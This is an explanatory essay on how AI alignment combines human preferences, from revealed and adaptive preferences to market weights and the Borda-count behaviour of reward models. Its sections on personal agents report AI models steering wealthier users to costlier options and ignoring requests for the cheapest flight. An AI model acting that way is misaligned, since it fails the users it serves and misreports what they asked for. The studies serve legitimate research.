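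Lotteries are also a favourable case for revealed preferences because subjects could see every option and its odds, and their choices affected nobody else. People choosing a college usually know less about their options and odds, and their choices can affect others.

### When choices mislead

Inferring what people want from what they do requires a model of how they choose. The most common one in AI research is:

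P(choice) is proportional to exp(k × expected utility of that choice)

Here k measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The prediction depends only on k multiplied by the utilities, so we can't infer k and the utilities separately from her choices. Someone with k = 1 and utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 behaves exactly like someone with k = −1 and utilities of −0.9 and −0.1, who tends to pick the option that is worse for her. Hardly anyone would believe the second description, but ruling it out requires an assumption about human rationality that we can't get from the choices alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to decisions they thought about for longer.

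Even with the right model, choices depend on what people can afford and which options are available. The religious annotator, for example, could choose only among secular answers. Choices also provide little evidence of people's preferences in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies. Gabriel points out that these situations may matter a great deal morally.

People sometimes choose things that harm them, because they don't know the consequences, are addicted, or care too much about the present. They also have preferences about how others live, and some want others to fail. Gabriel argues that counting such preferences automatically could restrict other people's freedom or happiness. In the college example, a better-off customer might choose A because she wants fewer students to find out how to pay for the colleges she is applying to. In the company's log, her choice looks the same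 as that of someone who finds financial aid boring.

Deprivation can change what people ask for, which is perhaps the most serious problem for a company worried about excluded groups. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may accept hardship more easily than people from more fortunate backgrounds. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to poor circumstances "adaptive preferences."

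Suppose 10 of the 30 low-income customers have concluded that they could never afford college and have stopped looking at anything about paying for it, so they choose campus advice when they use the assistant. Financial-aid information would still do them as much good as before, so their utilities are still 0.9 for C and 0.1 for A. But in the log, 55 customers now choose A and 20 choose C. Weighting by income previously gave C its true support of 55%, but with these choices it gives 37%. Recruiting more low-income students wouldn't fix this if they had given up at the same rate.

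The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse, though. A student who picks a cheap local college may have given up on the others, or she may want to live near her grandmother. An outsider who assumes she has given up may override a choice she would defend. Giving her accurate information about aid would help show which is true. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. More information therefore can't show which preferences to serve.

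An AI system can be part of the environment people adapt to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction. If so, checking whether users get what they ask for won't show whether a system respects them or has changed what they want. If the college assistant rarely mentions financial aid, its users may stop expecting to hear about it and continue to rate the assistant highly.

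### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Many of these objections are old in economics and philosophy, but much alignment research still treats preferences as if they were values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% neither define nor describe values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. They also found that 90% treat values as measurable and 91% don't name a group whose values the system should follow.

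The sample probably overstates how often researchers use preferences. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT, and looked at highly cited work up to 2024 that cites them. Researchers who cite papers about learning from human feedback are likely to use preferences. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but only 51% of the time on whether it treats values as fixed or changing, so the reported figure of 53% for fixed values means little. The finding about definitions has some independent support from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, which found that definitions of value alignment itself were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

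A preference doesn't include the reason for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences may extend them to new situations in the wrong way. Suppose two low-income students both choose option C over option A, one because she is afraid of debt and the other because she wants to apply to more expensive colleges. They will probably disagree about whether to recommend a large loan, but a system couldn't have predicted that from their first comparison.

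Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always put their values on one scale. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, even though she doesn't think they are equally good. A reward model must give each option a single score, so it can't represent this.

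### The best reply for preferences

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that AI should not follow aggregated preferences, because even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. But finding out what people aspire to also requires evidence, which will again be what they say, what they do, or what they conclude after thinking about it.

Something similar is true of people's objective interests, such as health, education and security. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want, and that AI shouldn't act against them. These interests would give the company a good reason to tell low-income students about aid, but the company couldn't work out from them whether a particular student should move away from home. She is much more likely to know that than the company is. A developer that sets her preferences aside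 has to rely on someone else's judgement, which can also be wrong.

The critics also concede a good deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against quality. They regard informed preferences as a partial solution to the problem of changing preferences. Most importantly, they argue that models already learn standards such as helpfulness or truthfulness from annotators' comparisons. On this view, developers can keep the method and drop the claim that it satisfies anyone's preferences.

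This seems to be the strongest defence of preference data, but the developer then has to justify the standard. Suppose the college company asks its better-off customers which answer they would rather receive. They will choose A. If it instead asks which answer would do more for a student whose family can't pay the fees, many would probably choose C. Only the question has changed, so its wording may matter as much as the choice of whom to ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, which again raises the question of who has standing.

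### Answers that change when the question does not

Comparisons can teach a model a standard only if people's answers reflect a real view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that these answers, called non-attitudes, may be close to random when the same question comes up months later. In other cases, people care about the subject but form a view on the spot from whatever they happen to notice.

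Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in existing data. In PRISM, one participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, relying heavily on whether the content gave anyone a reason to care.

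They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two prompts had the same meaning, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, so it may not hold for harm ratings in general.

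The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, and removing the highly inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who rates almost everything at 100 is also very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves the trained model.

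People also change their answers to questions that clearly matter. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2026) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given differences in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and expected years of life gained. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed every attention check. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session.

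On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed more often when the features favored different answers. Models trained on a person's own choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group, and predictions mostly got worse over time.

Some of these changes may be improvements. Many participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they believed, which would make their later answers the ones to use, or they may have been getting tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, even over several sessions.

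### Asking again, rewording and asking why

The cheapest check is to ask some questions twice. The college company could give each of its 75 customers 20 comparisons and repeat two of them a week later, with the answers in the opposite order. This adds 10% to the work and produces 150 repeated answers. If people change their minds 15% of the time, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about six percentage points, or slightly more because each person contributes two answers. A high rate on simple greetings suggests that the company should drop those comparisons. A high rate on questions about debt suggests that people need more information or more time. (Repeated answers also help to tell people who are undecided from people who disagree.)

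Rewording a description tests whether people are responding to its meaning. The company could describe the same grant as "money you don't have to pay back" to half the customers and as "federal student aid" to the other half, then swap the descriptions. If support for C depends on the wording, the company shouldn't treat either result as what students want until it knows what they took each phrase to mean.

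Both checks will miss someone who consistently answers a different question from the one the company had in mind, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting. They will also miss a student who has given up on college, since she may choose campus advice every time. In these cases the company has to ask for reasons. The reasons people give are not always the real causes of their choices, and the lottery experiment suggests that people are bad at describing their preferences in general terms. Explaining a single choice is probably easier. If a student says she skipped the aid information because grants are only for people with top grades, the company can tell her that the Pell Grant depends on financial need, and then ask her again.

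## Learning from market choices when some people have little or no money

A developer can infer what people want from what they buy instead of asking them. Willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something, depends on both how much she wants it and how much money she has. A mother with $50 left at the end of the month may want a tutor for her son far more than a millionaire wants a second boat, but the sales data will include the boat and not the tutor. A system that measures what people want by what they spend therefore learns a mixture of what they want and how much money they have. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi worked out what that mixture is.

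### Why a market weights people by income

Negishi showed that a competitive market distributes goods exactly as a planner would who maximised a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is one divided by her marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility she would get from one more dollar. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Each person spends her money where it does her the most good. If another dollar of bread would give her more utility than another dollar of shoes, she buys more bread and fewer shoes. When she has finished adjusting, her last dollar adds the same utility whatever she spends it on. Call this amount λ. For every good she buys, the utility of one more unit equals λ times the price.
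2. Divide both sides by λ. The utility of one more unit, multiplied by 1/λ, equals the price. Everyone pays the same price, so this product is the same for every buyer, rich or poor.
3. Now imagine a planner who has the same goods to hand out and wants the largest weighted sum of utilities. She moves a loaf from Ana to Ben whenever one more loaf adds more utility for Ben, multiplied by his weight, than it does for Ana, multiplied by hers. She stops when the products are equal.
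4. If the planner's weights are 1/λ, step 2 means that the market's distribution already satisfies her stopping rule. Because each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, no other distribution gives a larger sum.

A common assumption is that utility is the logarithm of income, so a 10% raise does everyone the same amount of good. An extra dollar is then worth 1/income, and each person's weight equals her income. Suppose Ana has $5, Ben has $1, and there are six loaves of bread. At a price of $1, Ana buys five loaves and Ben buys one. A planner who gives Ana x loaves and maximises 5 × log(x) + 1 × log(6 − x) also picks x = 5. With equal weights, the planner would give them three each. If Ben's income falls towards zero, so does his weight.

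The result depends on the logarithm. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, someone with five times the income gets 25 times the weight. If an extra dollar does everyone the same good, all the weights are equal and willingness to pay is a fair measure of utility. Anyone who measures benefit by adding up dollars is making this last assumption, often without saying so.

The theorem also requires that no buyer or seller can move prices, that people know what they are buying, that they can buy everything that matters to them, and that trades affect only the people who make them. Few real markets come close to meeting these conditions. Even when they all hold, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the weights, which depend on who owned what at the start. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) restates two standard results: a competitive market is efficient,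 meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing, and any efficient outcome can be reached by first redistributing what people own. In the bread example, giving one person five loaves and the other one loaf is efficient, and so is giving them three each.

### The same weights in climate economics

Economists have used these weights for decades in models that calculate how much countries should charge for carbon emissions. Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, gives two practical reasons for using them. Without them, in a model that weights everyone equally, the best policy includes huge transfers from rich regions to poor ones, which modellers considered politically unrealistic. The weights also produce a single carbon price for the whole world, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

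Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objects that the weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions, and that most people who use the models have never heard of them. The models are also inconsistent, because they assume that a dollar does less good for a rich future generation than for a poorer present one, but not that it does less good in a rich country than in a poor one.

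William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models, has replied that if the distribution of wealth is unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no moral force. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but not of a result that a government treats as advice. The political argument about transfers doesn't settle much either. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's article points out that even if no redistribution will ever happen, a government can still weight people equally when it chooses among the policies available to it.

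Lang reran Nordhaus's model with equal weights and no transfers. The best uniform carbon price for 2025 rose by about 15%. When each region could have its own price, total emissions fell by 21%. The higher uniform price is mostly due to Africa, which has the fastest-growing population and suffers the most damage from additional emissions. Lang compares the market weights to "one dollar, one vote".

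A change of 15% is modest given how unequal the world is. Lang proves that equal weights raise the uniform price only if poorer countries want a higher price than richer ones. The choice of weights therefore matters most when rich and poor want different things, and in the college example they want opposite things.

### The college assistant with market weights

Suppose each better-off customer has five times as much to spend as each low-income customer, and the 25 non-users have no money of their own to spend. With logarithmic utility, the weights are 5, 1 and 0 respectively. Except in the last row, each entry below is the number of people times their weight times their utility.

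| Group | People | Weight | A: campus advice | B: mixed advice | C: financial-aid information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off customers | 45 | 5 | 135 | 123.75 | 67.5 |
| Low-income customers | 30 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Low-income non-users | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Market-weighted total | | | **138** | **135.75** | **94.5** |
| Unweighted average utility | | | 0.325 | 0.4675 | 0.63 |

Option A wins, although it has the lowest average utility of the three and C has the highest.

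Negishi's theorem is about goods that people buy separately, whereas the assistant gives everybody the same answer. But the company would end up with the same weights if it picked the answer people would together pay the most for. For small amounts, someone would pay her gain in utility divided by her marginal utility of income for an improvement. A better-off customer would pay 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to get A instead of C, and a low-income customer would pay only 0.8 to get C instead of A, even though she would gain far more utility.

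The low weight and the zero weight each distort the result in a different way. If the company gave all its customers a weight of 1 and still ignored the non-users, C would win with 40.5, against 36.75 for B and 30 for A. If it kept the customers' weights of 5 and 1 but gave the non-users a weight of 1, B would win with 145.75, against 140.5 for A and 117 for C. Any weight above 0.3 for the non-users would change the result from A to B. A group therefore needs some money to affect the decision, though very little can be enough when the decision is close.

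### Six ways of being outside a market

Poverty is only one reason someone's interests may be missing from market data. Some of the people discussed below have no money, some have money but no right to use it, and others can't trade at all.

| Who is missing | Indirect trace in the data | What the trace leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People too poor to buy | Small purchases, debts, spending by charities | Everything they would buy with more money |
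| People who work unpaid, such as someone caring for a parent | Household spending; the price of hired care | Who in the household decided, and what the carer would have chosen |
| People who can't legally trade, such as young children | Spending by parents or guardians | Wishes the adult doesn't share or know about |
| People not yet born | Savings, inheritances, investment in things that last | Anyone whose ancestors had nothing to leave |
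| People harmed by others' trades | Cheaper houses near an airport, medical bills, lawsuits | Harm that the victims can't prove or can't afford to avoid |
| Animals | Vet bills, higher prices for free-range eggs, donations | Animals that no buyer thinks about |

Most of these traces reflect somebody else's willingness to pay. If a mother counts her child's utility at half her own, the child's market weight is half of hers. In the college example, the child's weight would be 2.5 if the parent is a better-off customer and 0.5 if the parent is a low-income one. A hen's weight also depends on how much shoppers care about hens and how rich those shoppers are. Gifts from charities are useful evidence that someone is in need, but the amounts depend on the donors' means and sympathies.

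People harmed by others' trades are a different case because they may have plenty of money. Economists call such a harm an externality. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply the term to any AI system that affects people who haven't agreed to it and aren't compensated. Their examples include surveillance, unfair screening of job applicants, and a social network that divides its users into echo chambers. Another is the fall in wages when AI systems replace workers, which is a pecuniary externality because it reaches people through prices. This last harm is a particular problem for a system that learns from spending, because workers whose wages fall have less to spend, so their preferences count for less in the next round of data.

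### When spending stands in for need

The best-known example of this mistake comes from American health care, before the current generation of AI. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complicated illnesses for extra help. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

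At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The algorithm predicted costs well enough for both groups, but Black patients had cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because poverty and distrust of doctors keep people from getting care. All of these patients had insurance, so spending can understate people's needs even when they aren't shut out of the market. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that fixing the gap in chronic conditions would raise the Black share of the patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

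The manufacturer confirmed the result in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a mixture of health and cost instead, which reduced the gap in chronic conditions by 84%. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

### Personal agents that guess what a user can afford

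The health algorithm was built to predict costs, but nobody asked the AI agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) to consider money. The researchers ran 325,000 experiments in which agents recommended flights, health insurance or computer-science PhD programmes. They tested 13 models on 32 invented users, all named Alex, who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every Alex made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and every agent chose from the same 200 options.

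Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area with usable results. The price gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 less expensive for poor users.

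Wealthy travellers may prefer more expensive flights, and Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prices, not how well the recommendations suited anyone. Their clearest evidence comes from requests for the cheapest flight, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A firm price limit nearly removed the gap for most of the capable models, so stating a maximum price protects users better than asking for the "cheapest" flight.

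Blocking the agents' access to users' finances reduced the flight gaps to under $20, but blocking employment data raised Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap from $284 to $317 a month. Agents that could read a user's emails but not their profile still showed about a third of the original flight gap. GPT-5-nano looked up the financial information but hardly used it, so access to this information doesn't always lead an agent to steer rich users to more expensive flights.

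The study doesn't establish how the models came to do this. They may have picked it up from text that accurately describes richer people buying more expensive things. The users were invented, and each was clearly rich or clearly poor, which probably makes the gaps larger than they would be for real people.

For PhD programmes, wealthier users tended to get recommendations for higher-ranked universities, and poorer users for fully funded places. This could be excellent advice for a student who can't pay, but it could also keep her from hearing about a better university that would have given her a scholarship.

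### Money as a training signal

Some researchers want to bring money into training deliberately, because a comparison between two responses doesn't record how much the annotator cares. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using comparisons alone can always find the best model, because comparisons don't show whether correcting dangerous medical advice on one prompt matters more than improving the style on two others. They therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected over 25,000 answers.

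One model was trained on the amounts and another on the comparisons alone. They gave the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time respectively. When each case was weighted by its amount, the model trained on amounts did better, 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on questions of style. These results are what one would hope for if the amounts measure importance, but there were only five annotators and none of them actually paid.

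Whitfill and Slocum keep income out of the results in two ways. They assume a dollar is worth the same to each annotator however much money she has, and they divide the amounts each annotator offers by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If a rich annotator offers $50, $25 and $5 for three improvements and a poor one offers $10, $5 and $1, their scaled answers are identical. Whitfill and Slocum also say they aim to learn the developer's preference, not to combine different people's preferences.

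The scaling would cause trouble for a company that wanted to combine customers' utilities, because it removes differences in how much people have at stake overall as well as differences in income. Suppose all 75 customers of the college company stated an amount for each pair of answers. The better-off customers care less about the choice, so their amounts vary less, and scaling would count their utilities about 1.9 times as heavily as those of low-income customers. Option B would then win among the customers, whereas C would win with equal weights.

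Advertising can make a model's output depend directly on who can pay. Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the text that a model writes. Each advertiser has its own language model, which represents what it wants the text to say. In one version, the probability of each next word is the average of the advertisers' probabilities, weighted by their bids. Suppose a private university bids 5 and a community college bids 1, and their models give the word "campus" probabilities of 80% and 20%. The combined probability is (5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 6 = 70%. A charity that explains student aid but has no advertising budget gets a weight of zero, as do students, unless the company adds a separate term for what readers want.

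### Serving the customer and serving everyone else

An assistant that follows the market's weights might still do exactly what its operator wants. Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of what happens to others. Social alignment means pursuing society's goals, taking into account everyone the system affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer. It works, but it also makes politics more polarised, and he leaves it running. The system already does what Mark wants, so better engineering won't fix the polarisation. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment needs laws, norms and other outside pressure.

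*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for animals. In its test, ten AI models booked activities for users who never mentioned animal welfare, across 13 scenarios with six to eight options each. For example, a user who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville could get a bullfight or a flamenco show. An agent choosing at random would have avoided the options that harm animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the two worst did so 19% of the time.

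Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made a harmful option the closest match to each request, so an agent that always picked the closest match would score near zero. The scores suggest that the models usually gave the animals' interests less weight than a good match, but they don't show that the models prefer to harm animals. The scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions described the agent's employer as an ethical travel company that cares about animals, so the weight given to the animals' interests depended on what the company chose.

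The scores also varied by activity. Agents avoided the harmful option 83% of the time when the user wanted to swim with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time for a marine park in Orlando. They tended to do better on activities whose welfare problems the public discusses more (rank correlation 0.58). With only 13 scenarios this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that these systems give animals weight roughly in proportion to how much people talk about them.

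Some writers on AI predict that even if engineers solve alignment, people will mostly use aligned systems for their own consumption. Few customers would pay for an assistant that worked for humanity in general when they could have one that worked for them. Gifts and charity made up only about 3% of a typical American household's spending in 2019, and most people keep eating meat even if they dislike how farms treat animals. On this view, AI will multiply the wealth of people who already have some, and will help others only as much as the owners want.

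One objection is that people also act on their values by voting for taxes, public schools and laws against cruelty, and aligned systems would presumably obey those laws. A weaker objection is that rich people will eventually run out of things to buy for themselves and give more to moral causes, but people today are far richer than their ancestors and not obviously more generous. The prediction therefore seems plausible for what people will buy but less so for what they will support as citizens, which is a reason not to treat purchases as the whole measure of what people value.

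### What prices get right

Purchases have the same weaknesses as other choices. They also have the same strengths, because the buyer gives up something real and doesn't have to explain herself. Purchases can also show that she wants one thing much more than another, which a vote between two options can't. The amount that people with similar incomes would pay for something is therefore decent evidence of how much they want it. The college company could use this evidence to learn which kind of campus advice its better-off customers value most.

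Prices also combine what millions of buyers know about their own lives, without anyone having to collect it. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents that shop for people could weaken this advantage. When agents misread what their users want, prices stay accurate only if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Agents built on the same few models might make the same error for millions of people. Market data would then reflect the agents' mistakes as well as the users' incomes, and a system trained on that data would learn both.

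### Remedies and their costs

The most direct correction is a distributional weight, which multiplies each person's willingness to pay by her marginal utility of income. With logarithmic utility, this means dividing by income. The college company would divide better-off customers' amounts by 5 and leave low-income customers' amounts unchanged, and C would win among the customers. But someone has to decide how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. If the company wrongly assumed that it falls with the square of income, it would divide by 25 and count a better-off customer's utility at a fifth of a low-income customer's. The company would also need to know its customers' incomes, the same information that misled the personal agents. Weighting may also lead to a choice that costs more money. In Lang's model, carbon prices that are higher in rich countries cut emissions with the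 least loss of utility, but not at the lowest cost in dollars. And the weights can't account for the 25 non-users, who have no payments to multiply.

Equal budgets would give people with little or no money something to spend. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) builds on an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of a special currency, which AI agents use to bid on the user's behalf for shared resources such as computing power. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

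Suppose the college company gave all 100 people 100 credits to spend on several decisions about the assistant. If each better-off student bid 30 credits on A and each low-income student bid 80 on C, C would beat A by 4,400 credits to 1,350. If there were only one decision, everyone would have a reason to bid all their credits, and the option with the most supporters would win. People might also bid strategically. Tomašev and colleagues add that a more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents would need some other way to be heard. The company would also have to stop better-off students from buying credits from low-income students.

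A direct measure of need leaves money out altogether. The health algorithm's makers did this in part when they added illness to its target. But it is hard to find a measure without the same fault. Doctors can diagnose an illness only when the patient sees them, so counting diagnoses also misses people who rarely get care. The college company could ask what each family can afford, but students who have never applied for aid may not know what they are missing. Someone also has to define need, and a definition based on fees would leave out a student who can pay them but must support her parents.

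Finally, society could set some of the goals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "mission economies", in which the designers of a market reward agents for work on shared problems. Korinek and Balwit focus more on what counts as a shared goal. They accept that no society can agree on how to rank every option, but think it can agree on parts of a ranking, often in the form of rights. An AI system would then be socially aligned if it never went against those parts. Larger groups will agree on less, and children, foreigners and animals have no vote. Korinek and Balwit also warn that someone who acts on society's behalf without any democratic check can become a dictator if he misjudges what people want.

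Still, partial agreement can rule out some options. Most people would probably accept that students should hear about aid they are entitled to, even if they disagree about how much of the answer should cover it. The company would then have to reject A, whatever its better-off customers were willing to pay, but it would still have to choose between B and C.

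## What standard reward training does with disagreement

Reward training assumes that one set of scores explains everybody's choices. In the college example no set can, because the 45 better-off customers rank campus advice (A) above mixed advice (B) above financial-aid information (C), and the 30 low-income customers rank them in the reverse order. Training still produces scores, and they put the three options in the same order as an election under a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

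### Why the scores follow the Borda count

In a Borda count with three responses, each customer gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. A gets 90 points, B 75 and C 60. Dividing by the maximum of 150 gives Borda scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A response's Borda score is also the probability that a randomly drawn customer prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. For instance, 40% of customers prefer B to A and 60% prefer B to C, which averages 50%.

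Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on a mixed population ranks responses by these scores. In the proof, p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a response is preferred to one whose reward is lower by x. The proof assumes that every pair of responses is compared equally often.

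1. The loss is minus the sum, over all ordered pairs, of p(a, b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b)).
2. Raise the score r(a) very slightly. For each other response b, the loss changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), the predicted chance that a wins minus the actual share.
3. At the minimum these differences must add up to zero for every response, since otherwise a small adjustment would lower the loss. So a's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
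4. Now take two responses, a with a higher score and c with a lower one. Against any other response, a has the higher predicted chance of winning. Against each other, a's chance is above 50% and c's is below. So a has the higher average predicted win rate and, by step 3, the higher Borda score. If their scores are equal, so are their Borda scores.

For the 75 customers, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. Only the differences matter, so B can be set to 0. These rewards predict that A beats B 57% of the time and beats C 63% of the time. The true share is 60% in both cases, so both predictions are wrong, but they average 60%, as step 3 requires.

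The proof does not require people to choose in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, but he and those who rediscovered it assumed that the model was true. The equation is more troubling when the model is false, because training then combines people's preferences as a vote would, with nothing to indicate that this has happened.

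The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that p(a, b) is the true share in the population, and independent scores, so that training can raise one response's score without moving another's. It also requires the loss to have a minimum. If one response wins every comparison, there is no minimum, because training can always lower the loss by raising that response's score further. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a minimum and keeps the Borda order. No real reward model has unlimited data or independent scores. Most pairs of responses get a single label, and a neural network computes all the scores from shared parameters.

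Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the result in a small simulation, where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. For options below 0.8, everyone's utility equalled the number itself. For options of 0.8 or more, utility was twice the number for half the population and zero for the other half, so average utility still equalled the number. The learned scores closely matched the Borda scores and differed from average utility. Under the Borda count, 0.79 wins about 89% of its comparisons and 0.9 only about half, although 0.9 has the higher average utility.

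### If only the majority's label survives

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments do this and treat the minority's votes as noise. Every p(a, b) then becomes 1 or 0. The proof still works, but a response's average win rate is now the share of other responses it beats by majority. Ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule.

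Among the 75 customers, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the order doesn't change. But the labels are now identical to those 75 unanimous customers would give. Without a penalty on large scores, the gaps between fitted scores would keep growing as long as training continued, because no label contradicts them.

The Copeland rule and the Borda count can also disagree about the winner. Suppose the 30 low-income customers liked the mixed advice (B) best, then financial-aid information (C), then campus advice (A). A still beats each of the others by 45 to 30, so it wins under the Copeland rule. B wins the Borda count, because it loses to A but beats C with everyone's support, which gives it a score of (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7, while A's score is still 0.6.

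Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count's sensitivity to lower rankings also gives people a reason to lie. In this variation, the better-off customers could claim to like C more than B. B's score would fall to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.6. Annotators probably can't coordinate like this without knowing a lot about each other, but an organised group of users pressing feedback buttons might.

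### From a 60% majority to 93% of answers

The reward model's scores affect people only through the policy. At the exact optimum of the training described earlier, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where 1/β is the optimisation strength. The table uses the original 75 customers and assumes the starting policy gives each response equally often.

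| Response | Borda score | Fitted reward | Starting policy | Strength 1 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: campus advice | 0.6 | 0.27 | 33% | 43% | 93% |
| B: mixed advice | 0.5 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 6% |
| C: financial-aid information | 0.4 | −0.27 | 33% | 25% | 0.4% |

At strength 10 the assistant gives A about 230 times as often as C. The 40% of customers who like C best get it once in 250 answers, and the evidence about them is the same as at strength 1. The customers' average utility is also lower than under the untrained policy (0.41 against 0.48), because the Borda order in this example is the exact reverse of the order by average utility.

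The result also depends on the starting policy, because the scores determine which responses become more common relative to it. If the starting policy had given C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, training at strength 1 would still leave C at 72%. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however much people like it.

These percentages come from a formula that Halpern and colleagues derive for a policy that can represent any distribution over responses and reaches the exact optimum. They don't measure how closely trained language models follow it. Developers often stop training well before the optimum, and errors in the reward model can lead the policy to a different result. Still, any method that increases the reward strongly enough will favour the top-scoring response, whether 51% or 99% of annotators preferred it.

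### When one answer comes in four wordings

A response's Borda score depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In the variation where low-income customers like the mixed advice best, B wins with 0.7 to A's 0.6. Now suppose the language model that writes the candidates produces campus advice (A) in four slightly different wordings, and customers have no consistent preference among them. Each wording of A ties with the other three and gets 60% against B and against C, for a Borda score of (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.54. B now loses to four alternatives and beats one, so its score is (4 × 0.4 + 1) / 5 = 0.52. A now wins, even though customers' preferences between A, B and C are the same as before.

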